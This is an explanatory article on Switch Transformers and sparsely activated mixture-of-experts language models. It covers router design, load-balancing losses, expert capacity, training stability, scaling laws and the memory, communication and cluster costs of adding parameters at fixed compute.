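# Switch Transformers and the scaling argument for sparsely activated language models

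## What is a sparsely activated language model, and where did the idea come from?

A sparsely activated language model, also known as a mixture of experts (MoE), is a neural network that predicts text and uses only some of its parameters for each token. Parameters are the numbers a network adjusts during training, and a token is a word or a piece of a word. The more familiar dense language model uses every parameter for every token. In a sparsely activated model, some layers contain many parallel networks, called experts. A small learned function, the router, scores the experts for each token and picks one or a few to process it.

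Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) presented the best-known early example of a sparsely activated language model in *Switch Transformers*, which describes a family of Google models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each routed layer in these models sends a token to a single expert. They argued that this design lets the number of parameters grow while the compute per token stays almost the same, and that the extra parameters make the model better. Researchers have since disagreed about whether the gains hold in very large models, in small ones, and against dense models with equal resources.

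### Inside a transformer layer

The Switch Transformer modifies the transformer, a network design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for machine translation. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of 512 numbers in the original model, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main steps. Attention comes first and lets tokens exchange information: it updates each token's vector with a weighted mix of information from other tokens. A feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately, with the same weights at every position:

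FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

Here x is the token's vector. The matrix W₁ expands it from 512 numbers to 2,048, the maximum function replaces negative values with zero, and W₂ brings the result back to 512 numbers. The attention and feed-forward steps each add their output to the vector that entered them, through a residual connection. A token that skips the feed-forward step therefore still reaches the next layer, with the vector it had after attention.

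The feed-forward network is a convenient place to put experts for two reasons. First, it contains most of a layer's parameters. In the original model, its two matrices have 2 × 512 × 2,048, or about 2.1 million, weights, compared with about 1 million for one attention step. Second, it processes each token separately, so a designer can give different tokens different feed-forward networks without changing how tokens exchange information.

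### Parameters, compute and loss

The usual measure of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. Each weight in a dense model requires about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOPs to process a token. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights and takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) therefore estimates that training takes about 6N FLOPs per token. By this estimate, training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs.

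Doubling the parameters of a dense model doubles the computation needed for each token, both in training and in use. Larger models also need more training text to perform as well as they can. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) described the combined effect as roughly quadratic growth in training computation with model size.

Routing loosens the tie by splitting a model's size into two quantities. *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (Clark, de las Casas et al., 2022) distinguishes active parameters, which are used for any one token, from total parameters, which the model stores. In a dense model the two numbers are equal. Suppose we replace the feed-forward network above with eight experts of the same size and send each token to one of them. The layer then stores about 16.8 million feed-forward weights but uses 2.1 million per token,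 plus 4,096 for a simple router that turns 512 numbers into eight scores.

Training aims to reduce the loss, the model's average prediction error. The loss for a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, measured in nats. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 in one place and 0.25 in another, the losses are 0.69 and 1.39 nats, which average 1.04. Perfect prediction gives a loss of zero. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, or about 2.8 in this example. Fedus and his co-authors use negative log perplexity, which is the loss with a minus sign, so −1.04 is better than −1.10. Small differences in loss can matter. A fall from 1.60 to 1.50 raises the typical probability of the correct token from about 0.20 to 0.22.

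### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from quantities such as model size and the amount of training data. Kaplan and his colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. When data was plentiful, the loss followed a power law in the number of parameters:

L(N) = (K/N)^0.076

K is a fitted constant. Doubling the size of the model multiplies the loss by 0.95. The improvement is regular, but at this rate halving the loss takes a model about 9,000 times larger. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also concluded that most of a growing compute budget should go into model size. With ten times the compute, the best model was about five times larger and trained on only about twice as much data.

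This result motivated the Switch Transformer. Fedus and colleagues took model size, data and compute as the three established axes of scaling, and proposed a "fourth axis" of increasing parameters while keeping FLOPs per example constant. Kaplan's power law does not establish that this axis exists, because parameters and compute per token rise together in ordinary dense transformers, and the fit cannot separate their effects on the loss. Kaplan and colleagues did find that transformers that apply the same weights repeatedly, and so use more compute per parameter, perform slightly better than standard transformers of equal size. Extra compute therefore seems to help by itself, but the value of extra parameters without extra compute needed a separate test.

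The advice to favor size over data did not last. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 dense models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 billion to 500 billion training tokens. They fitted this formula, in which N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

L(N,D) = c + a/N^α + b/D^β

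The constant c is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The size term, a/N^α, is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the data term, b/D^β, is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. Training compute is about 6ND, so on a fixed budget, reducing one term increases the other. The best compromise was to double the training tokens whenever the model size doubled.

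By this standard, the largest dense models of the time had trained on far too little text. The table applies the formula to two of them and to Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their prediction. The formula is often named after that model. The constants come from a later refit, and the loss terms are extrapolations because the formula was fitted to models of at most 16 billion parameters.

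| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Size term (nats) | Data term (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 0.059 | 0.132 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 0.050 | 0.132 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 0.081 | 0.075 |

Gopher and Chinchilla used about the same training compute. Chinchilla is a quarter of the size, which increases the size term of its loss, but its extra training data reduces the data term by more. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, against Gopher's 60.0%. The extra data may not explain all of the improvement, because Chinchilla also used a better optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights), which helped on its own in smaller tests.

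Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI published the refit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published chart and found that the original paper's constants fitted them badly. The paper had rounded its constants, and its fitting procedure had stopped too early, as the original team confirmed. The published constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20. The corrected figure agrees with the team's two other methods and with the way they trained Chinchilla, so the paper's main advice still holds.

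Kaplan's team reached a different answer partly because they used a fixed training schedule, which by Hoffmann's account made short training runs look worse than they needed to. They also worked mostly with small models and left the embedding table, which converts tokens into vectors, out of their parameter counts. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) simulated the Chinchilla formula under those last two conditions and recovered an exponent close to Kaplan's. A power law fitted over one range of sizes can be inaccurate outside it, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local empirical models. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of the Kaplan and Chinchilla laws, and on one large set of training runs it cut the Chinchilla form's error in extrapolating to larger models by about two thirds.

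"Switch Transformers" appeared 14 months before this correction and explicitly followed Kaplan's advice to train large models on relatively little data. If the parameters in extra experts act like ordinary parameters, they can shrink only the formula's size term. For a model like Gopher that term is about 0.05 nats, so by the formula, adding experts could lower its loss by at most that much without more training data. The formula may not apply to sparsely activated models, however, because it has a single parameter count, N, and they have two.

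### From local experts to GShard

The idea of experts is 30 years older than the Switch Transformer, and its original purpose was to stop different parts of a task from interfering with each other in a single network, not to save compute. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, published in 1991 by Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, described training several small networks together with a gating network, the ancestor of today's router, which assigned each expert a share of responsibility for each case. The test task was to tell four vowels apart in recordings of 75 speakers. Mixtures of four or eight very simple experts reached the same accuracy as ordinary networks of similar size, 90% on new speakers, in about half as many passes through the training data. Training still required every expert's output on every case, so the method saved no compute per case. In every run, all but two or three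 experts ended up with a share of practically zero.

Shazeer and his colleagues at Google used experts to add parameters with little extra computation. Their 2017 language models placed a routed expert layer between two recurrent layers, which read text one word at a time. For each word, the router chose four experts of about 1 million parameters each. The team varied the number of experts from 4 to 4,096 while holding compute at about 8 million multiply-and-add operations per word. The model with four experts, all of them always active, performed about as well as a conventional model with the same compute. The model with 4,096 experts had over 4 billion parameters and reached 24% lower perplexity, a gain of about 0.27 nats.

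This is a direct test of adding parameters at fixed compute. The result supports the later Switch argument, though the networks were recurrent and used far less compute per word than later transformers. Shazeer and colleagues also ran into the imbalance seen in 1991. Their router tended to favor a few experts, which then received more training and were chosen even more often, so they added penalties that pushed the router to spread tokens more evenly. They also believed that a router had to choose at least two experts per token in order to learn, which the Switch paper later challenged.

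GShard, a Google system for dividing giant models among many chips, brought expert layers to large transformers. Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues (2020) replaced every other feed-forward network in a translation transformer with an expert layer and sent each token to at most two experts (top-2 routing). Their largest model had 600 billion parameters and translated 100 languages into English. Increasing the parameters 16-fold, from 37.5 billion to 600 billion, raised training compute only 3.6-fold, from 6 to 22 TPU core-years. Their best dense model had 2.3 billion parameters, took 235.5 core-years to train and translated less well. Some later accounts, such as the survey *Tackling Multimodal Learning Challenges with Mixture-of-Expert* (2026), credit the Switch Transformer with bringing experts into large transformers, but GShard preceded it by about half a year.

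Despite these results, most builders of large language models kept to dense designs. Fedus and his co-authors attributed this to three obstacles. First, sparse models are more complex because they need a routing algorithm with its own balancing rules. Second, they need more communication because experts sit on different chips, so each token's vector has to travel to its expert and back, and top-2 routing can double this traffic. Third, training was unstable, particularly in the 16-bit number format that makes it fast, and GShard had fallen back on slower 32-bit arithmetic throughout. The Switch design addresses the first two obstacles by sending each token to one expert, and adds separate measures to keep training stable.

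## How does a Switch Transformer send each token to one expert?

A Switch layer replaces the feed-forward network in every second layer of most Switch models, and in every layer of the largest. It receives each token's vector x after the attention step, runs only the expert that the router scores highest, and multiplies the output by the probability the router assigned to that expert.

### One token, four experts

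The router is a matrix W with one row per expert. Multiplying W by the token's vector gives one score for each expert:

h(x) = W·x

A softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_i(x) = e^(h_i) / Σ_j e^(h_j)

If expert i has the largest probability, the layer's output is

y = p_i(x)·E_i(x)

where E_i is an ordinary feed-forward network with its own weights. The numbers in the following example are invented. Take a token whose vector has only two entries, x = (1, 2), and a layer with four experts.

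| Expert | Row of W | Score h | e^h | Probability p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.4, 0.8) | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.60 |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.2) | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.22 |
| 3 | (−0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.13 |
| 4 | (0.5, −0.5) | −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.05 |

The token goes to expert 1. Suppose that expert turns x into (0.5, −1.0). The layer multiplies this by 0.60 and outputs (0.30, −0.60). The residual connection adds the output to the incoming vector, so (1.30, 1.40) moves on to the next layer. Experts 2, 3 and 4 do not process this token.

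### How the router learns

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Picking the largest score gives no usable gradient. If a small change in W moves expert 1's score from 2.0 to 2.01, expert 1 still has the largest score. A layer that output E_1(x) alone would produce the same result, so the gradient would be zero and the router would never improve.

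Multiplying by p_1(x) fixes this, because p_1 changes smoothly with the scores. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to p_1 is 0.5, so the loss on our token would fall if expert 1 contributed less. The gradient on expert 1's own score is then 0.5 × p_1(1 − p_1), or 0.12. The gradient on the score of any other expert j is −0.5 × p_1·p_j, which gives −0.066, −0.040 and −0.015 for experts 2, 3 and 4. Training moves each score against its gradient, so expert 1's score falls and the other three rise. After enough such updates, expert 2's score overtakes expert 1's, and similar tokens start going to expert 2. If expert 1's contribution had been useful, the gradients would have the opposite signs, and training would raise expert 1's score and lower the others.

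All four rows of W change in this example, although only one expert ran. *Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026), a study of over 2,000 training runs, suggests that with a single active expert each token may update only one row, so the rows cannot calibrate against each other. That would be true if the router scored every expert independently, but a softmax over all the experts ties their scores together, so one token can update every row.

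The router gets no information about how the other experts would have done. Expert 2 gains most in the example only because it already had the second-highest probability, and it may be no better for this token than expert 4. Fedus and colleagues compared this to the exploration problem in reinforcement learning, where a system that always picks the option it currently rates best may never find a better one. They tried several kinds of randomness. Multiplying the router's input by a little random noise, called input jitter, gave a loss of 1.468, against 1.471 for always picking the top expert. Drawing the expert at random according to the router's probabilities was much worse, at 1.570.

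*Switch Transformers* uses jitter throughout, but a gain of 0.003 nats is weak evidence that jitter helps. Zoph, Bello and colleagues tested jitter of up to 1% on larger models in *ST-MoE* (2022), a Google follow-up with two of the same lead researchers. The loss rose from 1.755 to 1.777, and they dropped jitter.

### Capacity and dropped tokens

Nothing so far stops the router from sending most tokens to the same expert. This is a practical problem because Google's TPU chips need to know the size of every array before a program runs. Each expert therefore has a fixed number of slots:

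expert capacity = (tokens in the batch / number of experts) × capacity factor

A capacity factor of 1 gives each expert just enough room for an even split of the tokens, and a larger factor adds spare room. Suppose the router divides a batch of 800 tokens among four experts, sending them 320, 210, 180 and 90.

| Capacity factor | Slots per expert | Dropped tokens | Empty slots |
|---|---|---|---|
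| 1.0 | 200 | 130 | 130 |
| 1.25 | 250 | 70 | 270 |
| 1.6 | 320 | 0 | 480 |

With a capacity factor of 1.25, expert 1 has room for 250 of its 320 tokens, and the layer drops the other 70. A dropped token skips only this expert step and continues through the residual connection. Empty slots waste memory and computation because the chips fill them with padding.

The published code fills the slots in reading order, so later tokens are the ones dropped. Zoph and colleagues explain that if the layer instead kept the tokens with the highest probabilities, an early token could lose its slot to a later token. A model that predicts text from left to right could then learn to get hints about the coming words from which tokens had been dropped.

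Real drop rates were much lower than in the example. Fedus and colleagues typically saw fewer than 1% of tokens dropped, whatever the number of experts. In their test with 128 experts, cutting the capacity factor from 2.0 to 1.0 raised the loss only from 1.554 to 1.561 and sped up training from 860 to 1,000 examples per second. Even higher drop rates had little effect in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a particular task. A model that Zoph and colleagues fine-tuned with 10.6% of tokens dropped scored 86.5 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and one with 0.3% dropped scored 86.7.

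When one expert overflows, others have room, so Fedus and colleagues tried rerouting the extra tokens instead of dropping them. Their method, No-Token-Left-Behind, sends each overflowing token to its second-choice expert and repeats the step until almost every token has a place. It brought no measurable benefit. They suspected that once the network has learned to associate certain tokens with certain experts, sending a token to an unfamiliar expert may hurt performance more than letting it skip the expert layer.

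### The load-balancing loss

Capacity limits how much damage an uneven split can do, but it does not make the split more even. For that, Switch training adds a penalty to the loss for each Switch layer:

load-balancing loss = α·N·Σ f_i·P_i

N is the number of experts, and the sum runs over all of them. f_i is the fraction of tokens for which the router gave expert i the highest probability. P_i is the average probability that the router gave expert i across all tokens, including those sent to other experts. The constant α, set to 0.01, controls the strength of the penalty. The table shows the penalty for three invented cases with four experts.

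| Split | f | P | N·Σ f·P | Penalty (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.25 for each | 0.25 for each | 1.00 | 0.0100 |
| Lopsided | 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 1.72 | 0.0172 |
| Collapsed | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 4.00 | 0.0400 |

The factor N keeps the load-balancing loss at 1 for an even split, however many experts there are. For a complete collapse onto one expert, the loss is N, so the penalty grows with the number of experts. With 128 experts and the loss weighted by 0.01, the penalty would be 1.28 nats, nearly as large as the language-modeling loss.

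Only P can pass a gradient back to the router, because f is a count. The counts act as weights, so the more tokens an expert received, the more strongly the penalty pushes its probability down. The penalty therefore controls the load only indirectly, and a low penalty does not by itself prove that the load is even. Suppose the router gave every expert a probability of almost exactly 0.25 for every token, but expert 1's was always slightly higher. Expert 1 would receive every token, yet the penalty would be about 0.01, the same as for an even split. The gradient would still lower expert 1's probability, so this state should not last.

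In a collapsed layer, the router sends nearly every token to a few experts. With four experts and a capacity factor of 1.25, one expert can process 31% of the tokens in a batch, so if every token chose it, the other 69% would skip the layer. The remaining three experts would learn nothing, because an expert receives gradients only from tokens it processes. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) distinguishes this loss of quality from a loss of speed. When experts are on different chips, uneven routing leaves some chips idle while the busy ones finish.

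Fedus and colleagues tried values of α, the weight on the penalty, from 0.1 down to 0.00001 in powers of ten, and found that 0.01 balanced the load quickly without interfering with the main training loss. If the weight is too large, the router spreads tokens evenly even when some experts suit them much better than others.

### Keeping training stable

Balanced models could still fail in training, partly because of the number format. The fast 16-bit format, bfloat16, is far less precise than 32-bit float32, and the softmax can turn a small rounding error into a large one. In an example from Zoph and colleagues, ten scores equal 128 and one equals 128.5. The exact probability for the highest score is 0.142. But bfloat16 rounds 128.5 to 128, which makes all eleven scores equal and lowers that probability to 0.091.

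Fedus and colleagues therefore ran only the router in float32 and kept the rest of the model in bfloat16. They converted the router's results back to bfloat16 before any chip sent data to another, so communication stayed cheap. They compared three versions of a model with 32 experts early in training:

| Number format | Loss | Examples per second |
|---|---|---|
| float32 throughout | 1.718 | 1,160 |
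| bfloat16 throughout | 3.780 (diverged) | 1,390 |
| bfloat16, router in float32 | 1.716 | 1,390 |

The mixed version was as fast as pure bfloat16 and as stable as pure float32.

The size of the starting weights also affected training. Weight matrices start as random numbers with a standard deviation of √(s/n), where n is the number of inputs and s is a scale that is normally 1. Fedus and colleagues cut s to 0.1, which makes typical weights about three times smaller. After 3,500 steps, three runs with the smaller scale averaged a loss of 2.72, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Three runs with the usual scale averaged 3.60, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so their results depended heavily on the random start. The smaller scale worked for models with 223 million to more than a trillion parameters.

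Fine-tuning datasets are often small, and a model with many extra parameters can memorize them. The standard defense is dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's values at each training step. Fedus and colleagues kept the usual rate of 0.1 in most of the model and raised it to 0.4 inside the experts. Compared with 0.1 everywhere, this raised scores from 84.7 to 85.2 on GLUE, another set of language tests, and from 19.1 to 19.6 on a news summarization task. They described this as an improvement on four tasks, but scores on the other two, SQuAD and SuperGLUE, did not change. Raising dropout to 0.3 throughout the model gave worse scores on three of the four.

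These measures did not stabilize every model. Switch-XXL, with 395 billion parameters, was sometimes unstable. Fedus and colleagues stopped its training before the planned million steps and listed the instability as an unsolved problem. The 1.6-trillion-parameter Switch-C showed no instability. Switch-XXL has a quarter of the parameters but does about seven times as much computation on each piece of text, so instability seems more closely related to compute than to parameter count.

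### What later models kept and replaced

Zoph and colleagues took up that problem a year later. They found that running the router in float32 was not enough at the largest scales, because its scores could grow so large that even 32-bit numbers rounded them badly. They added a second penalty, the router z-loss. It squares log Σ_j e^(h_j) for each token, averages the squares over all tokens, and multiplies the average by 0.001.

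For the token in the first example, the logarithm is 2.5 and the penalty is about 0.006 nats. Adding 100 to all four scores would not change the router's probabilities, since the softmax depends only on differences between scores, but it would raise the penalty to about 10.5 nats. The z-loss therefore keeps the scores small, which keeps rounding errors small, without determining which expert the router chooses. Capping the scores would work less well, because the cap would apply after the rounding error had occurred.

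In tests with 32 experts, all three runs with the z-loss were stable, compared with four of six without it. The loss also improved slightly, from 1.755 to 1.741. Three stable runs are weak evidence, because if the z-loss did nothing and two thirds of runs were stable anyway, all three would still be stable about 30% of the time. Later evidence is mixed but mostly favorable. *OLMoE* (2024), the report on an open model with 7 billion parameters, found that the z-loss reduced loss spikes and lowered the loss, while slowing training by about 2%. Li and colleagues saw little effect when they removed it from models with at most 300 million active parameters, but kept it because router instability usually appears in models with more than a billion.

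Many newer systems have given up fixed capacity. *MegaBlocks* (Gale, Narayanan and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way for GPUs to process a different number of tokens for each expert, without dropping tokens or padding empty slots. The system trained up to 40% faster than Tutel, then a leading library for training such models. Li and colleagues found that this "dropless" routing lowered loss slightly but consistently, except in layers with 1,024 experts. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a report on NVIDIA's training software, describes support for both dropless routing and capacity limits, and for running the router in float32.

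Mellum 2, a recent 12-billion-parameter coding model from the software company JetBrains, runs its router in float32 and uses a load-balancing loss, as Switch does, but gives the loss a weight of 0.001, a tenth of Switch's (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026, *Mellum2 Technical Report*). It also adds the z-loss and replaces capacity limits with dropless routing. In short tests, capacity factors between 1.0 and 1.5 made no meaningful difference to quality. Dropless training steps were about 15% slower at first, but the gap narrowed as the router learned to spread tokens evenly. Mellum 2 sends each token to eight of its 64 experts, whereas Switch sends each token to one.

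In *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) replaced the load-balancing loss with a bias for each expert, which the layer adds to the expert's routing score only when choosing where to send a token. After each batch, the bias falls by 0.001 for every expert that received more tokens than average and rises by 0.001 for every expert that received fewer. In the four-expert example, if expert 1 has been overloaded and expert 2 underloaded for 200 batches in a row, expert 1's adjusted score is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 and expert 2's is 0.22 + 0.20 = 0.42, so the token now goes to expert 2. The layer still multiplies expert 2's output by the original 0.22. The bias changes where tokens go without adding a gradient that competes with the language task.

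Wang and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, compared the bias with a load-balancing loss of weight 0.001. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the busiest expert received 72% more tokens than an even share with the loss, but only 4% more with the bias. The bias also lowered perplexity from 9.56 to 9.50, an improvement of only about 0.006 nats. A model three times larger improved by the same amount.

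DeepSeek later used the bias in its large model DeepSeek-V3. According to Li and colleagues, the company found that the bias was not enough on its own in that model and added a weak load-balancing loss. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) describes a similar recipe that combines a bias, a z-loss with a weight of 0.0001, and a weak balancing penalty computed separately for each text sequence.

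Adjusting the bias in fixed steps also has a weakness. *ID Balancing* (2026) points out that large steps react quickly but overshoot, while small ones are precise but slow, and proposes corrections that grow with the imbalance. Wang and colleagues had already tried steps proportional to the imbalance, which balanced the load slightly better but did not improve perplexity. Li and colleagues found that steps of 0.001 could hurt models with 512 or more experts. With 512 experts, the average routing probability is about 0.002, so a single step is about half the average. In smaller layers, a wide range of balancing settings gave nearly the same loss, and the number and size of the experts mattered much more.

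## Does the compute per token stay fixed while the parameters grow?

The fourth axis that Fedus and colleagues proposed exists only if a model can add parameters while its FLOPs per token stay the same. The published model dimensions are enough to check this, mostly with arithmetic.

### Counting parameters and FLOPs

Switch-Base is the sparsely activated counterpart of T5-Base, a dense Google model with 223 million parameters. T5-Base has 24 feed-forward networks, 12 in the encoder, which reads the input, and 12 in the decoder, which writes the output. Each network has three weight matrices, where the original transformer had two. Each matrix maps between a token's vector of 768 numbers and 2,048 hidden values, so one network has 3 × 768 × 2,048, or about 4.72 million, weights.

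Fedus and colleagues turned 12 of the 24 networks into expert layers. With 128 experts, each of those layers gains 127 extra copies of the network:

12 × 127 × 4.72 million ≈ 7.2 billion

Adding the original 223 million parameters gives 7.4 billion, the size reported in the paper. The same calculation reproduces the paper's other Switch-Base sizes. The last column of the table compares the router's weights with those of the one expert a token uses.

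| Experts per layer | Calculated parameters | Reported parameters | Router size relative to one expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.07 billion | 1.1 billion | 0.3% |
| 32 | 1.98 billion | 2.0 billion | 0.5% |
| 64 | 3.79 billion | 3.8 billion | 1.0% |
| 128 | 7.41 billion | 7.4 billion | 2.1% |
| 256 | 14.66 billion | 14.7 billion | 4.2% |

Fedus and colleagues list 124 billion FLOPs per text sequence for both T5-Base and the 128-expert Switch-Base, which has 33 times as many parameters. By contrast, T5-XXL, the largest dense T5 model, has about 50 times the parameters of T5-Base and needs about 50 times the FLOPs, 6.3 trillion per sequence.

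The figure of 124 billion must leave out the router or round it away, because the router does grow. It has one weight for every pairing of a vector entry with an expert, so its size relative to one expert is

number of experts / (matrices per expert × hidden width)

In Switch-Base, routing a token takes about 2% as much compute as running it through an expert, or 128 / (3 × 2,048). The 12 routers add 1.2 million weights, half a percent of T5-Base's total.

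The approximation is weaker for Switch-C, the 1.6-trillion-parameter model. It represents each token as a vector of 2,080 numbers, and each expert has 2 × 2,080 × 6,144, or about 25.6 million, weights. With 2,048 experts in each of 30 layers, the experts hold 1.57 trillion parameters, nearly the whole model. Each router has 2,080 × 2,048, or 4.3 million, weights, a sixth as many as an expert. Attention in an encoder layer uses another 17 million weights, so the router adds about 10% to the weights that a token passes through in that layer. At 12,288 experts, the router would use as much compute as the expert it chooses. With a smaller hidden width in each expert, this would happen at a lower expert count.

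### Dividing a model among chips

One chip cannot hold a model of this size, so training systems split the work. In data parallelism, every chip holds a full copy of the model and processes different text. The chips communicate only at the end of a training step, to combine their gradients, but the model has to fit on one chip. In model parallelism, each chip holds a slice of every weight matrix and all the chips work on the same tokens. This allows larger models, but the chips have to add up their partial results in every layer, in both the forward and backward passes.

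Because each expert is a complete network, a system can also put different experts on different chips and send tokens to them, which is called expert parallelism. Fedus and colleagues combined it with data parallelism and generally recommended one expert per TPU core. Every core then has the same attention weights and router but a different expert.

Suppose four chips share a batch of 800 tokens, with four experts and a capacity factor of 1.2. A Switch layer then works as follows:

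1. Each chip runs the router on its own 200 tokens.
2. It packs them into four parcels, one per expert, with 200 × 1.2 / 4 = 60 slots each. It drops tokens that do not fit and pads empty slots.
3. The chips exchange parcels. Each chip keeps one and sends three, so the chip with expert 1 ends up with four parcels of 60 slots.
4. Each chip runs its expert on all 240 slots.
5. A second exchange returns the results to the chips that sent the tokens.

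*One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026) uses the usual names for the two exchanges, dispatch and combine. Both are all-to-all, meaning every chip may send data to every other chip.

The capacity limit applies to each parcel separately, so a token can be dropped because its own chip's parcel is full, even when parcels from other chips have room. In the example, the layer runs its experts on 960 slots to process 800 tokens, which is 20% more feed-forward work than a dense layer would do. A Switch layer therefore matches the FLOPs of its dense counterpart only if the capacity factor is 1 and the router's computation is not counted.

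Switch-C uses only expert and data parallelism. Each core holds one expert from each of the 30 layers, about 0.8 billion weights in total, plus a copy of the rest of the model, which is roughly as large. Doubling both the experts and the cores leaves the number of weights on each core almost unchanged, which let Fedus and colleagues grow the model while keeping memory per device manageable. Compute per token stays fixed, but the number of chips still has to grow with the parameters.

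Switch-XXL needed model parallelism as well, because its experts are much larger. It has 395 billion parameters but uses the same 6.3 trillion FLOPs per sequence as T5-XXL. Fedus and colleagues described balancing FLOPs, communication and memory in this mixed layout as complex, and chose the layout by experiment.

### Memory and communication

Training keeps every expert's weights, gradients and optimizer data in memory, even for experts that a given token doesn't use. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* gives figures for the dense model Llama-405B that work out to 18 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 4 for the gradient and 12 for the optimizer. At that rate, T5-Base would need 4 GB and Switch-Base 133 GB. An optimizer that stores fewer numbers per parameter would reduce both figures but not change the ratio between them.

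Stored parameters do not always take up the most memory, however. DeepSeek-V3 has 685 billion parameters and uses 37 billion per token. NVIDIA's engineers calculated that training it on 256 GPUs would need 199.5 GB per GPU, while an H100 has 80 GB. Weights, gradients and optimizer data take 68.5 GB, and the other 131 GB holds activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass needs. Activation memory depends on the batch, the depth of the model and the number of experts each token uses, so adding idle experts does not increase it. The engineers saved 26 GB per GPU without any extra computation by changing where the layer multiplies by the router's probability.

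Communication per token also levels off as experts multiply. According to the same report, a GPU with T tokens sends about

T × k × d × (P − 1)/P

numbers in each exchange, where k is the number of experts per token, d is the length of a token's vector and P is the number of GPUs that share the experts. With four GPUs, three quarters of the tokens leave their GPU. With 128 it is 99%, so the volume can hardly rise further. In Switch-Base each token's vector takes about 1.5 KB in each direction per expert layer, whether there are 128 experts or 1,000.

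The distance the data travels does grow. More experts need more GPUs, and once they no longer fit in one server, the tokens move over links with roughly a tenth of the bandwidth. In models like DeepSeek-V3, whose experts span several servers, the exchanges can take up to 60% of training time before optimization. Routing and reordering tokens adds about 9% to the time for each layer even afterward. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* describes one remedy: 

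the servers first gather data from each other, each server discards what its own devices do not need, and only then do the devices inside a server exchange tokens. With 16 devices sharing the experts, this raised training throughput by about 15%, according to the 2025 report.

Fedus and colleagues measured the combined effect of these overheads on 32 TPU cores. T5-Base processed 1,600 examples per second, while Switch-Base, with 128 experts and nominally the same FLOPs, processed at most 1,000, so each example took at least 1.6 times as much machine time. They cautioned that such speeds depend on low-level software as well as on the algorithm. The sparse model can still reach the same quality in less total machine time if it learns enough more from each example.

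### Finding the best activation rate on a real cluster

If extra parameters cost no FLOPs, a planner who counts only FLOPs should keep adding them. Sarkar, Tang and Zha of Amazon tested this reasoning in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, published in August 2026. They trained about 150 sparsely activated models with 0.1 to 2.7 billion active parameters and up to 79 billion in total, and fitted this scaling law:

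L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/r^λ + j/(r^δ·N^γ·G^η) + e

N is the total number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, r the activation rate, and G the granularity, which is how many times smaller an expert is than the dense network it replaces. The first two terms correspond to the size and data terms in the Chinchilla formula. The next two are penalties for leaving parameters inactive, and e is a constant.

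The table applies the fitted constants to three models with 14.5 billion active parameters, 1.42 trillion training tokens and a granularity of 4. Each takes 1.2 × 10²³ FLOPs to train.

| Activation rate | Total parameters | Size term (nats) | Inactivity penalties (nats) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73 billion | 0.616 | 0.230 | 1.428 |
| 4.4% | 330 billion | 0.525 | 0.282 | 1.390 |
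| 1.5% | 967 billion | 0.469 | 0.327 | 1.379 |

The loss keeps falling, which supports the claim that parameters help at fixed compute, but the gains shrink. Going from 73 to 330 billion parameters lowers the loss by 0.039 nats, and nearly tripling the parameter count from there lowers it by another 0.011. By the same formula, training the largest model on 18% fewer tokens would cancel that last gain, which would happen if the cluster ran it 18% more slowly in the same training time.

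The Amazon researchers therefore built a second model, which estimates how fast a cluster can train a given design. It combines timings of individual operations on the hardware with formulas for scheduling and communication, and it searches for the best way to split each design among the GPUs. Simple FLOP counts would be badly wrong because each expert in a large layer gets few tokens, and treating the layer's many small matrix multiplications as one big one can overstate GPU efficiency by up to ten times. In tests on up to 512 GPUs, the estimates were off by 9% to 13% on average.

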